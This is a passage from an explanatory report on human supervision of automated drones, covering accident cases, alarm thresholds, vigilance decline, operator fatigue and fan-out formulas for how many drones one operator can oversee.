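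These cases were selected, so they show that poor feedback can cause accidents but not how often it does. They also pose a problem for Norman's remedy, because the control wheel was turning in front of three people and none of them attended to it. Norman recognised this and admitted that designers did not yet know how to present such information well. In a later essay on automated cars, he summarised his old argument as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because its supervisors become complacent. The two versions are compatible, since an autopilot that hides small faults gives its operator no reason to check more often.

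Showing how much the autopilot is correcting does not reveal every fault. The drifting satellite receiver described earlier causes no unusual corrections, so the operator would still need the camera to detect the drift.

### Automation surprises

Automation can surprise even operators who watch it closely. *Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) examines how this happens in airliner cockpits. The automation can act without a new command, pilots have gaps in their knowledge of how it works, and the display doesn't clearly show what it is doing. Pilots are then unsure what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

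Modes often cause such surprises. On some airliners, one dial sets either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. A crew that overlooks the mode can enter the number it intended and still descend at about four times the intended rate. Checking the number more often would not help, because the number is correct but the mode has changed what it means.

Remote operators have fewer ways to notice that something is odd, because they lack the touch, motion, sound and detailed view that a pilot on board would have. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations. The pilots talked about display indications more than anything else. Each described one occasion when they had stepped in unprompted and one when the system had prompted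 them to. In three of the nine unprompted cases, the aircraft had developed a failure that the system had not yet reported. The researchers asked for events that had ended well, so the figure doesn't show how often pilots catch unreported failures, but it does show that they sometimes can if the display gives some sign of the problem.

Everything on the operator's display arrives by radio, and the link may drop or the ground computer may freeze. A frozen screen looks like a steady flight because the height and heading stay the same and no new warning appears. Unless the display shows how old its data are, the operator must notice that the numbers are steadier than they should be.

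### Nogales, 2006

US Customs and Border Protection used a Predator B, a drone with a 66-foot wingspan, to patrol the Mexican border. The events that led to the drone's loss began when a screen froze. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. A lever on the pilot's console controlled the engine's fuel valve. The same lever on the camera operator's console controlled the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle position, which locked the iris. If that console took over flying the drone, the middle position shut off the fuel.

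On 25 April 2006 the pilot's console locked up, as the consoles had done 16 times since December. The pilot moved to the camera console and transferred control without using the checklist, which included a step to match the levers. According to NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the transfer took place at 03:32:57, and the automation responded to the lever by cutting the fuel. Four seconds later an engine-out warning appeared on the lower display. The pilot then had about two minutes before all telemetry stopped.

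The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, describes the camera console in front of him. Its upper screen did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. The lower screen showed the engine warning among several others, which the system had not ranked by urgency. A tone sounded, but it was the same for every fault, and the technician beside him thought that they had lost the satellite link.

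The pilot concluded that the second console had locked up too, so he and the technician cut the radio link, which should have made the drone climb to 15,000 feet and circle on its own until they restored contact. Cutting the link was a sensible response to a frozen console, but the drone had no engine power and could not climb. It had also started switching off equipment to save its battery, including the satellite link and the transponder that showed controllers where it was. It hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

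The NTSB said the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the flight instructor the agency had required. Repeated lockups, inadequate maintenance procedures and weak supervision by the agency contributed. The NTSB did not list complacency in monitoring among these factors, and the pilot said he skipped the checklist because he was in a hurry. But the NTSB also found that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had been able to diagnose the failure quickly, and it asked for clear, prioritised warnings of critical faults. A console that cannot take control until its levers match the other console's would have been better still, and the agency's contractor had proposed such a change by the time the NTSB wrote its letter.

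### Two Watchkeepers

The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone weighing up to half a tonne, gives its operators less direct control. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) explains that the onboard computer has full authority over the flying controls, so the crew can only send it commands.

On landing, the computer has to work out when the wheels have touched the ground. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that the manufacturer did not use a switch on the landing gear for this, since rough strips would probably break it. Software inferred touchdown from altitude and acceleration instead. (The nosewheel did have a switch, but it only kept the laser and radar from transmitting on the ground.)

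In October 2014 the drone WK031 was returning to West Wales Airport ahead of thunderstorms. The crew believed that its laser altimeter might misread over the wet runway and that the safety logic would then abort the approach, so they selected an override, according to FlightGlobal's report on the inquiry. The computer registered a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up and pitched the nose down, which is reasonable on the ground but destructive in the air. An object falls 15 feet in about a second, so anything the screen showed at that moment was of little use. The crew needed to know earlier, when they chose the override, which protections they were giving up.

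A second Watchkeeper crashed in 2015 after a similar false touchdown detection. The service inquiry called the detection logic flawed and warned that flying with it still carried an undefined risk unless someone could show that no other conditions would trigger the same error.

WK050 had the opposite problem on 13 June 2018. According to Forces News, it landed beyond its planned touchdown point and the computer did not detect that it was on the ground. As it neared the end of the runway, the system automatically aborted the landing, increased engine power and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided across a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres past the intended spot. Cutting the engine may have been the wrong choice, but the pilot reacted within 12 metres of climb and so was plainly watching. The published summary does not include what the pilot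 thought the drone was doing, so it is unclear whether a clearer display that it was going around would have changed the decision.

These crashes depended on how software classified a landing, and none of them is good evidence of complacency. After inquiries into two further Watchkeeper losses in 2017, the former head of the safety authority criticised the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked. According to Janes, he added that they had provided "a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper".

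### Docklands, 2023

On 14 July 2023 a pilot launched 500 small drones for a light show over the harbour at Melbourne's Docklands, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, states that the swarm could fly in winds of up to 8 metres a second but met winds more than twice that speed. The wind speed was on the screen throughout.

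The control software estimated the wind from data such as the drones' motor speed and angle of bank, and displayed it in the upper right corner of the screen. The wind passed the limit within ten seconds of the first reading, but the software gave no alert. The pilot did not know about the indicator, which the manufacturer had added in a software update a few months before. The organisation had no procedure to ensure that its pilots knew about new functions. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have stopped the show if they had noticed the reading.

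There were many other warnings. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were reporting errors, and within another half-minute 78 more were out of position. The software marked errors red if they needed immediate action, orange if the drone would return by itself, and blue if they were for information only. It marked out-of-position errors blue. That makes sense for one drone that has strayed 80 centimetres, but hundreds of blue errors at once meant that something was affecting the whole swarm, and the software had no colour for a swarm-wide problem.

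As the swarm moved towards the show area, the pilot commanded it to loiter (hold position). The first attempt failed because the pilot had not selected any aircraft. The second reached every connected drone, and most of them showed an "L" for loiter until the connection was lost. But the drones' motors could not hold them up even at full power, so they sank into the harbour. The "L" showed the command but did not show whether the drones could carry it out.

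The ATSB found that much of the cause arose before take-off. The last wind reading on the ground was only 1 metre a second below the limit, and the pilot knew that conditions higher up were likely to be worse. The pilot was also doing work normally assigned to others and was probably under pressure to go ahead. The organisation's own review mentioned the pilot's considerable confidence in the fleet's reliability, which may have influenced the decision to launch. That confidence does not explain why the pilot missed the wind reading, because nobody had pointed out the display to the pilot. ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) stressed that crews must know their systems, and the final report recommended that the manufacturer add an active alert for excessive wind.

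### Where to set an alarm

An alert with a low threshold catches nearly every fault but often sounds when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the alert to miss more faults.

False alarms and missed failures affect operators differently. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had participants, some of them licensed pilots, fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures with the help of an imperfect alarm. When the alarm tended to sound falsely, participants handled system failures worse because they had become less ready to respond to it, a readiness researchers call *compliance*. When it tended to miss failures, participants lost trust in its silence, which researchers call *reliance*, and did worse at their other tasks because they kept checking the gauges themselves.

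The separation is not perfect. In an experiment with McCarley, published in 2007, the same researchers found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt performance more than misses did. That experiment used 32 students, and it does not show that misses are less harmful in a real aircraft, where one missed fire could do more harm than many false alarms.

Rare faults make false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a fault occurs in one flight hour in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds in 1 per cent of the hours without one. In 100,000 hours there are 100 faults, of which the alarm catches 99. The other 99,900 hours produce 999 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the fault is real is therefore

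99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Ten in eleven of the detector's alarms are false, even though it can be described as 99 per cent accurate. The next table compares three thresholds for the same hypothetical fault.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 200 | 32% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% |

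Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more faults but adds 180 false alarms, or 12 for each extra fault. Lowering it again catches only 4 more faults and adds 799 false alarms, about 200 for each. The lowest setting is worthwhile only if missing a fault does more harm than interrupting the operator about 200 times.

That comparison assumes that the operator responds to every alarm. If false alarms lead the operator to respond to only half of the alarms at the low setting, the operator acts on about 50 of the 100 faults. An operator who responds to 95 per cent of alarms at the high setting acts on 76. The less sensitive alarm then protects the aircraft better, but a designer who tests the detector without an operator would wrongly choose the more sensitive one.

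The share of alarms that are false rises as aircraft become more reliable. If engineers reduce the fault rate to one in 10,000 hours without changing the low-threshold alarm, only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real. The organisation should therefore review its alarms whenever it improves the aircraft. It should also help the operator check alarms quickly, for instance by placing the engine's temperature and torque next to the warning, because a false alarm does much less damage if it takes two seconds to dismiss rather than two minutes.

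### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy for silent correction is to display how hard the automation is working and how much capacity it has left. A bar could show motor power against the maximum, or control movement against its limit. The Docklands software already used motor speed and bank to estimate the wind, so it had data that such a display could use, and a bar showing the motors at full power would have contradicted the reassuring "L". Norman supported this remedy with cases and thought experiments, but he did not compare crews with and without such a display. The unnoticed control wheel suggests that operators may overlook a bar alone. A bar that also triggers an alert when little margin remains seems safer for an operator with other work to do.

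Graded alarms have some experimental support. Norman objected to instruments that each sound a buzzer at a single threshold, and cited work by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz. Their *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) tested alarms that indicated, by colour or synthetic speech, how likely it was that a second display needed attention while participants did a tracking task. Such alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. Graded alarms still depend on what the designer thought to grade, as the swarm of blue errors shows.

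Displaying confidence can serve a similar purpose for advice. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter gave instructor pilots in a simulator an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. Others also saw its confidence change from moment to moment, and they stalled less often. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire about trust because it concerns what happened to the aircraft. The result applies to other systems only if their stated confidence is sound. A computer that concludes an aircraft is on the ground when it is 12 feet up may report high confidence, because it calculates both the conclusion and the confidence from the same readings.

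An operator who can see the next planned manoeuvre is less likely to be surprised by it and has a chance to object before it happens. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had participants choose between plans that software proposed for several unmanned vehicles. When the display showed the software's reasoning and uncertainty as well as the plan, participants performed better and trusted the software more, and their workload did not rise.

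Higher trust is good only if the software is reliable. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people explanations alongside an AI system's advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. These tasks were very different from operating a drone, but a drone operator may similarly accept a fluent explanation instead of checking the camera feed.

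The two results may differ partly because people had different opportunities to find the software wrong. In the vehicle experiment, it gave the wrong recommendation in three of eight missions because of outside information that the participants were told about. They therefore had both a reason to doubt the explanation and something to compare it with. An operator whose system errs once in 1,000 flights has much less of either. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (2025), a simulator experiment with 20 students, suggests that designers consider ways to increase operators' trust in automation. This is risky as general advice because an operator of a very reliable drone may already trust it enough to stop checking.

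An organisation choosing a display should therefore count responses to right and wrong advice separately. Suppose software is wrong once in 100 cases, and operators without explanations accept 90 per cent of its right advice and 40 per cent of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 97 and 60 per cent. Their share of correct decisions rises from about 90 to 96 per cent, so an organisation that looked only at this average would choose the explanations, even though operators now accept wrong advice one and a half times as often.

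## Planning the length and content of a watch

Even a good display is useful only while someone pays attention to it. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could keep noticing faint echoes.

### The vigilance decrement

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test of sustained attention. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step round a blank clock face once a second, and pressed a key whenever it moved two steps instead of one. They missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four in each half-hour after that. When volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline disappeared.

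Later laboratory work usually found the drop within 30 minutes, and sometimes within five when the task was demanding, according to a research review in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020). Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Joel Warm, who studied the subject for decades, held that watching uses up attention faster than the mind restores it. People rate vigilance tasks as hard work, and their detection falls faster when the signals are harder to tell apart, which supports his view. The rival explanation is underload, in which so little happens that the watcher gets bored and starts thinking about something else. The cause matters to an organisation because operators with depleted attention need rest, while bored operators need more to do.

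Some researchers doubt that either explanation matters much outside the laboratory. Peter Hancock argued that experiments create the decline by giving people dull displays and no say in what they do. Real operators also take breaks, talk and switch between tasks, which may let their attention recover. The best way to address these doubts is to test people on tasks closer to a drone operator's job.

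Kelley and colleagues tested 22 soldiers at a US Army laboratory, who watched a map in a drone simulator and pressed keys when a symbol changed or a threat appeared. Each soldier did two hours with 4 events a minute and two hours with 19, with a 15-minute break in between. In the quiet condition they got about 92 per cent right in the first quarter of an hour, 88 per cent in the second and roughly 80 per cent from then on. In the busy condition they stayed at about 91 per cent, which supports the idea that accuracy falls when people have too little to do, although on a second day it slipped in the busy condition too. The decline in the quiet condition was only just statistically significant, and even four events a minute is a lot for a drone on a long cruise.

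A larger simulation, in which 131 students each supervised four drones for two hours, gives more support to depletion. In its hardest task, software marked tanks in a photograph as hostile, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or reverse its strike recommendation. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly, in their proportions and gun length. For half the students, the software was right 60 per cent of the time. Their accuracy held for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. Students whose software was right 87 per cent of the time had a shorter and shallower dip. On an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, accuracy held up much better in the second hour.

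Warm's theory predicts that performance will decline more on the harder task, but it does not easily explain the recovery. Attention that has run out should not return just because the shift is nearly over. The students could see on the map that their drones were nearing the end of their routes, so motivation must have played a part. The late start of the decline also gives the sceptics some support, since a varied job seems to delay the decrement for longer than watching a clock face does.

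### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Many drone watches are quieter than either of these simulations. For *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hart (2010) had 30 people each supervise four unmanned vehicles in a four-hour simulated search-and-destroy mission. The vehicles largely ran themselves, and software prompted participants for a decision about the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The required work took up less than 2 per cent of the session. Participants sat in groups of three and could read, eat, talk and use their phones while cameras recorded them.

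Participants spent 34 per cent of the time attending only to the mission, 22 per cent watching it while doing something else, and 44 per cent not attending to it. Their undivided attention fell each hour until the third, then levelled off. They also made work for themselves, and were busy with the system for about 11 per cent of the session, roughly six times as much as the mission required, whichever interval they had.

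The winner gave the mission her undivided attention 75 per cent of the time. The man who came a close second spent two hours arguing about politics with another participant, during which he looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. Hart counted him as distracted 37 per cent of the time. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), which appears to report the same experiment, puts the figure at almost a third. The eight best performers were distracted 41 per cent of the time on average, hardly less than everyone else.

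Both papers conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention well. That is fair for this mission, where a target stayed available until someone found it and a late operator only scored lower. But an operator who looks 42 times an hour looks about every 86 seconds, and if a failure left only ten seconds to act, he would look in time in about one case in eight. The scores also measured how quickly people found and destroyed targets, not whether they caught the automation's mistakes, so they don't show whether the second-placed man was good at the part of the job that worries regulators.

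The average scores don't show how much participants differed. The quiet simulation produced both the best and the worst scores when compared with an earlier, busier version. More than a third of participants destroyed every hostile target, and five of the 30 destroyed none in four hours.

If regular glances work for some people, an organisation might prompt everyone to make them. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tested this with nine students, who each did one four-hour session with chimes to draw their attention back and one without. The chimes made no significant difference, and some students found them confusing when they were already watching. But the students were distracted for only 12 per cent of the time, so most had little to gain. The most distracted student did better than average with the chimes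 and worse than average without them, but one person's results are only suggestive.

Neither 44 nor 12 per cent is a reliable general rate for how often drone operators lose focus, since the two results came from nearly the same simulator. The second group had low scores for proneness to boredom and earned $400 for two sessions, compared with $125 for one in Hart's experiment. Either factor might have helped them stay focused, but nobody tested which one did.

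### Tired crews

A Predator crew's shift can last up to 12 hours, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. The article also quotes a former squadron commander on missions that run for months without a day of rest. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake" in a press interview. In surveys by Anthony Tvaryanas and other military researchers, crews commonly reported that long missions left them tired and struggling to stay focused.

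Surveys of fatigue among drone operators mix two problems. Attention declines within an hour on watch, and a break may restore it. Night shifts and short sleep make operators tired before the watch begins, and only sleep helps with that. The surveys also record how tired operators feel, which doesn't reliably predict how many failures they miss.

In 2025 doctoral research at Clemson University, participants inspected structures with a pair of drones whose software looked for defects. They trusted the drones less and found the work more demanding when fatigued, but they did not make significantly more errors than when rested. Fatigue may still cause errors that the experiment was too small or too short to detect. Ley and Carnaroli (2026) cite the research in *Building Safer Drone Operations*, an article for the trade site DroneLife, as evidence that even short shifts cause substantial fatigue,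 but they leave out the result on errors.

The lower trust runs against the common assumption that tired operators rely more on automation. In the simulation with tanks, too, students accepted the software's recommendations less often as the session went on, even when it was right in 87 per cent of cases and accepting more of them would have improved their results. Judging advice takes effort, and that may have been the first effort they gave up. If this happens in real operations, tired operators could reject good advice as well as fail to notice bad advice.

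### Tempe, 2018

Drone accidents rarely leave a record of where the operator was looking, but one road accident did. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to step in if it failed. A camera inside the car filmed the operator.

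The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her, but did not classify her as a risk, according to Bus & Motorcoach News's report on the investigation. The operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. The NTSB found that the operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. At that speed, it would travel nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and 17 metres in one.

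According to KQED's report on the preliminary findings, Uber's cars did not perform emergency braking while the computer was driving, in order to prevent erratic behaviour. The design therefore relied on an attentive operator as the last safeguard. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed the company for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and not doing enough to prevent their automation complacency, and it traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture, METRO Magazine reported. The state's weak oversight of testing contributed, as did Herzberg's impairment and her crossing away from a crosswalk.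 The NTSB recommended that states require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing on public roads, according to AZPM, an Arizona broadcaster.

The operator had been driving for only about 19 minutes before the crash, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). She was distracted for the whole trip, so her attention had not gradually declined, and the crash should not be treated as a vigilance decrement. A rule that relieved operators every half-hour would have made no difference. Her behaviour looks more like that of Hart's volunteers, who also had a machine that mostly worked and a phone within reach, though they lost only a few points for a late glance.

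### How long, and who relieves whom

The soldiers' results allow a rough comparison of watch lengths. The table assumes that accuracy is 92 per cent in the first 15 minutes, 88 per cent in the next 15 and 80 per cent after that, and that each new operator starts at 92 per cent.

| Length of watch | Average accuracy | Changes of operator in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 90.0% | 15 |
| 1 hour | 85.0% | 7 |
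| 2 hours | 82.5% | 3 |
| 4 hours | 81.3% | 1 |
| 8 hours | 80.6% | 0 |

Cutting the watch from one hour to 30 minutes gains five percentage points, but cutting it from eight hours to four gains less than one, because nearly all of the loss occurs in the first half-hour. The soldiers watched for only two hours at a stretch, so the figures for longer watches are probably too optimistic. They also don't account for hunger or a bad night's sleep.

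Short watches take more staff time for handovers. An operator who has just sat down doesn't know what the drone has been doing, and the plant operators Bainbridge described took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for a process before controlling it. If each new operator overlaps with the last one for 15 minutes and the watch lasts 30, two people are at the console half the time. An hour is a reasonable compromise for a task that depends on noticing small, silent signs, such as a slow drift between map and camera. The watch can be longer where a dependable alarm gives enough warning.

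Mackworth measured the benefit of alternating watches with rest, but his participants were watching a clock face. None of the drone experiments above compared crews who rotated with crews who did not. Organisations' limits come mostly from custom. Ley and Carnaroli report that well-run fleets borrow maximum shifts and minimum rest from crewed aviation, rotate crews on long operations and screen operators for fatigue before risky flights. Such limits make sense as protection against lack of sleep, but a ten-hour maximum does not prevent a decline in vigilance that happens within the first 30 minutes.

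The article's main evidence comes from a power-line inspection company that reduced its schedule breaches by 25 per cent and its "fatigue-driven risk events" by 20 per cent. The company introduced schedule tracking, monitoring and training at the same time, and the article mentions no comparison group. The drop in breaches also shows only that people kept to the schedule more often.

### Giving the operator something to do

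The evidence on secondary tasks seems mixed. In the 1993 experiment on complacency, other tasks made people miss failures. But Hart's participants sought extra work, and those who did more of it found and destroyed targets faster. The results probably differ because the people in the 1993 experiment were busy throughout, while Hart's participants were idle for most of four hours and had attention to spare.

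Extra work on a quiet watch can also do harm. In Hart's experiment, the people who intervened most got worse results from the automatic tracking, because they kept interrupting it, and answered questions about the mission less accurately. Kelley and colleagues tested two possible remedies, a secondary task in which some soldiers steered a camera to keep it on a target, and exposure to bright blue-green light. With groups of only five to ten people, neither result was conclusive.

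The kind of task probably matters more than the amount. In one of Warm's drone simulations, people became worse at detecting threat warnings over about half an hour. The decline disappeared in a follow-up where detecting a threat allowed them to destroy it. For a delivery drone, a useful task would make the operator consult independent evidence. For example, the system could ask every few minutes which landmark is in the centre of the camera picture. Unlike copying battery readings into a log, naming the landmark requires the operator to look at the picture. This is a proposal, so an organisation that adopts it should test whether operators then catch more drifts.

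### A second crew member

Less than five months before the Tempe crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019), while GM's Cruise used two. A second person might well have objected to the operator's phone use. But one crash after a change can't show that the change caused it, and how much a second person helps depends on how independently the two watch.

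In the Naval Research Laboratory's experiment about a third of people noticed a target that the automation had missed. If two such operators watched independently, the chance that at least one would notice is

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 ≈ 56%

Doubling the staff would then still leave almost half of such failures unnoticed, and that estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two people notice failures independently. Two people at the same screen see the same misleading map, and each may assume that the other is watching. A second person also provides company, which kept one of Hart's best performers alert but distracted the woman he was arguing with from her mission.

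The case for a second operator is stronger if the two have different jobs, with one watching the map and the warnings while the other watches the camera and can order the drone to stop. An organisation that can't afford two operators can still check on the one it has. Uber's car had a camera that showed where its operator was looking, and someone who reviewed a few random minutes of video from each shift would have had a good chance of noticing a habit of phone use before it led to a fatal crash.

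## Deciding how many aircraft one person may supervise

Most organisations want each operator to supervise more drones. A delivery company that needs one operator for every drone in the air has mostly just replaced its drivers with drone operators. How many drones one person can supervise depends on how long each drone can go without attention, and researchers working with ground robots turned this idea into a formula.

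### The fan-out formula

The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, which calls the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once the *fan-out*. It uses neglect time (*NT*), which is how long a drone keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else, and interaction time (*IT*), which is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again.

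Each drone runs alone for *NT* and then occupies the operator for *IT*, so it takes up a share *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the operator's time. The fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

If each drone runs for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, it takes up an eleventh of the operator's time, so one operator can supervise 11 drones.

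Olsen and Goodrich warned against lengthening the neglect time for its own sake. A slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it needs attention less often, but it also gets less done. They expected each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Much of that effort is thinking, which a log of mouse clicks does not record. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measured the fan-out and how long robots stayed active, and calculated the interaction time from those. Suppose drones run for 10 minutes between calls and an operator in a trial can keep six of them going. Each call must then take 10/(6 − 1) = 2 minutes of the operator's time, even if the log shows only one minute.

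### Time spent waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting, *WT*:

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

In the example, one minute of waiting cuts the fan-out from 11 to 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four drones on simulated strike missions. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by an unnoticed problem averaged 264 seconds. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so these times do not carry over to real flights, but the difference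 is large. An operator given more drones will therefore run into the monitoring problem described in the earlier sections well before running out of working time.

Counting the waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software that helped the operator. The reduction was 36 per cent for the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, too few to rank the designs with confidence.

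The corrected formula counts the time a drone spends waiting as time the operator spends working. This is reasonable when the operator has overlooked a problem, but less so when drones are queuing, because the operator is then busy with other drones whose needs the formula has already counted. The length of the queue also depends on the number of drones, so a waiting time measured with four drones cannot be used unadjusted in a calculation for twelve.

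A standard queueing model shows how quickly waits grow when calls come at random and some problems take longer than others, with the averages still 10 minutes and 1 minute.

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 12 seconds |
| 6 | 52% | 38 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 1 minute 5 seconds |
| 11 | 84% | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 20 | almost 100% | 9 minutes |

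With 11 drones, the number the original formula allows, a drone in trouble waits over two minutes on average. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Here a ninth drone would take the operator past that point. Real waits would also be longer, since the model leaves out any delay in noticing a call.

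### When every drone needs help at once

Even assuming that calls for help arrive at random is optimistic, because the model treats each drone's problems as independent of the others'. A thunderstorm, a lost navigation signal or a faulty software update affects the whole fleet at once.

Suppose 20 drones lose their navigation signal, and each needs 1 minute of the operator's attention within the next 5 minutes. One operator can help only 5 of them. In general, an operator can help *D*/*IT* drones before a deadline *D*, regardless of neglect time. If a better autopilot lengthened the neglect time from 10 minutes to 30, the fan-out would rise from 11 to 31, and an organisation might add drones accordingly. If all of them then lost their signal, the operator could still help only 5, leaving 26 without help instead of 6.

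Records of single drones don't show how often several will have emergencies at once. If each of 20 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an emergency in any hour, and the emergencies are independent, two or more drones will have one in the same hour about once in 5,300 hours. If the emergencies all come from storms that affect the whole fleet, all 20 drones will have one together once in 1,000 hours. The emergency rate per drone is the same in both cases, but the second fleet needs four operators ready to act, while the first hardly ever needs more than one.

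The wind at the Docklands show caused a shared failure of this sort.

### What the FAA's study could and could not find

The FAA paid a group of universities to examine how one person might supervise many drones. The project, known as A26, ended with ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022). (ASSURE is the alliance of universities that does drone research for the agency.)

One review began with about 200 papers and kept roughly half. Most described people working with groups of two to twenty simulated vehicles, and none was a field study of the kinds of missions companies now plan. Many of the experiments relied on participants' own ratings of their workload or their trust in the automation, while very few counted collisions, lost drones or breaches of airspace. Participants generally had no drone pilot's certificate, and the studies mostly covered cruising flight, with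 little on take-off and landing.

The team then built computer models of a supervisor at work. In the main model, one person in a control room watched up to 100 delivery drones in cruise. The number of drones rose at the start of each working period, held steady and fell before a break. The researchers varied the size of the fleet, the number of simultaneous launches and the length of shifts and breaks. They ran 8,875 trials of normal operations and 11,700 with a lost radio link, an emergency in the airspace or a mid-air collision.

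Workload rose with the number of drones and with the number launched together. The lengths of shifts and breaks had no significant effect. Most of the differences were small, even where they were statistically significant. Who handled an emergency mattered more. Passing the affected drone immediately to a separate supervisor for unexpected events added little work, and less than keeping it. An airspace emergency reduced workload because the grounded drones no longer needed watching.

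These results are weak evidence on whether one person can safely watch 100 drones. In 2021 the project dropped its planned experiment with human operators to make room for more modelling, so no person took part. The researchers also found no data for estimating the workload of supervising more than about 15 drones. They assumed that it grows with the logarithm of the number of drones, reasoning that much of the work is visual search. That assumption makes large fleets look manageable, because it implies that going from 50 drones to 100 adds no more work than going from 5 to 10.

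Workload is also a poor proxy for safety. The researchers programmed daydreaming to reduce the modelled supervisor's workload by 10 per cent, so an operator who stops paying attention looks better off on this measure. Fatigue had a negligible effect on workload, but ASSURE acknowledged that measuring task completion times or accuracy might have shown a larger effect.

A second model covered drones that must coordinate with each other as they drop burning spheres along a ridge to control a wildfire. In this model, the supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones, though the researchers suspected from field experience that the workload estimate was too high. They left simultaneous and cascading emergencies out of the delivery model, so 20 drones failing together remains untested.

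ASSURE's most useful proposals were the separate supervisor for unexpected events and a "watch supervisor" who checks that everyone else is paying attention. Industry experts told the researchers to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, most of which the drone would handle itself. A fleet of 1,000 would have more than 140 a day, enough to keep that first supervisor in practice. An ordinary operator with 20 drones would see about three a day and have to deal with few of them. The report also called for tests with real drones and trained people before anyone relies on its models.

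### Several operators sharing a fleet

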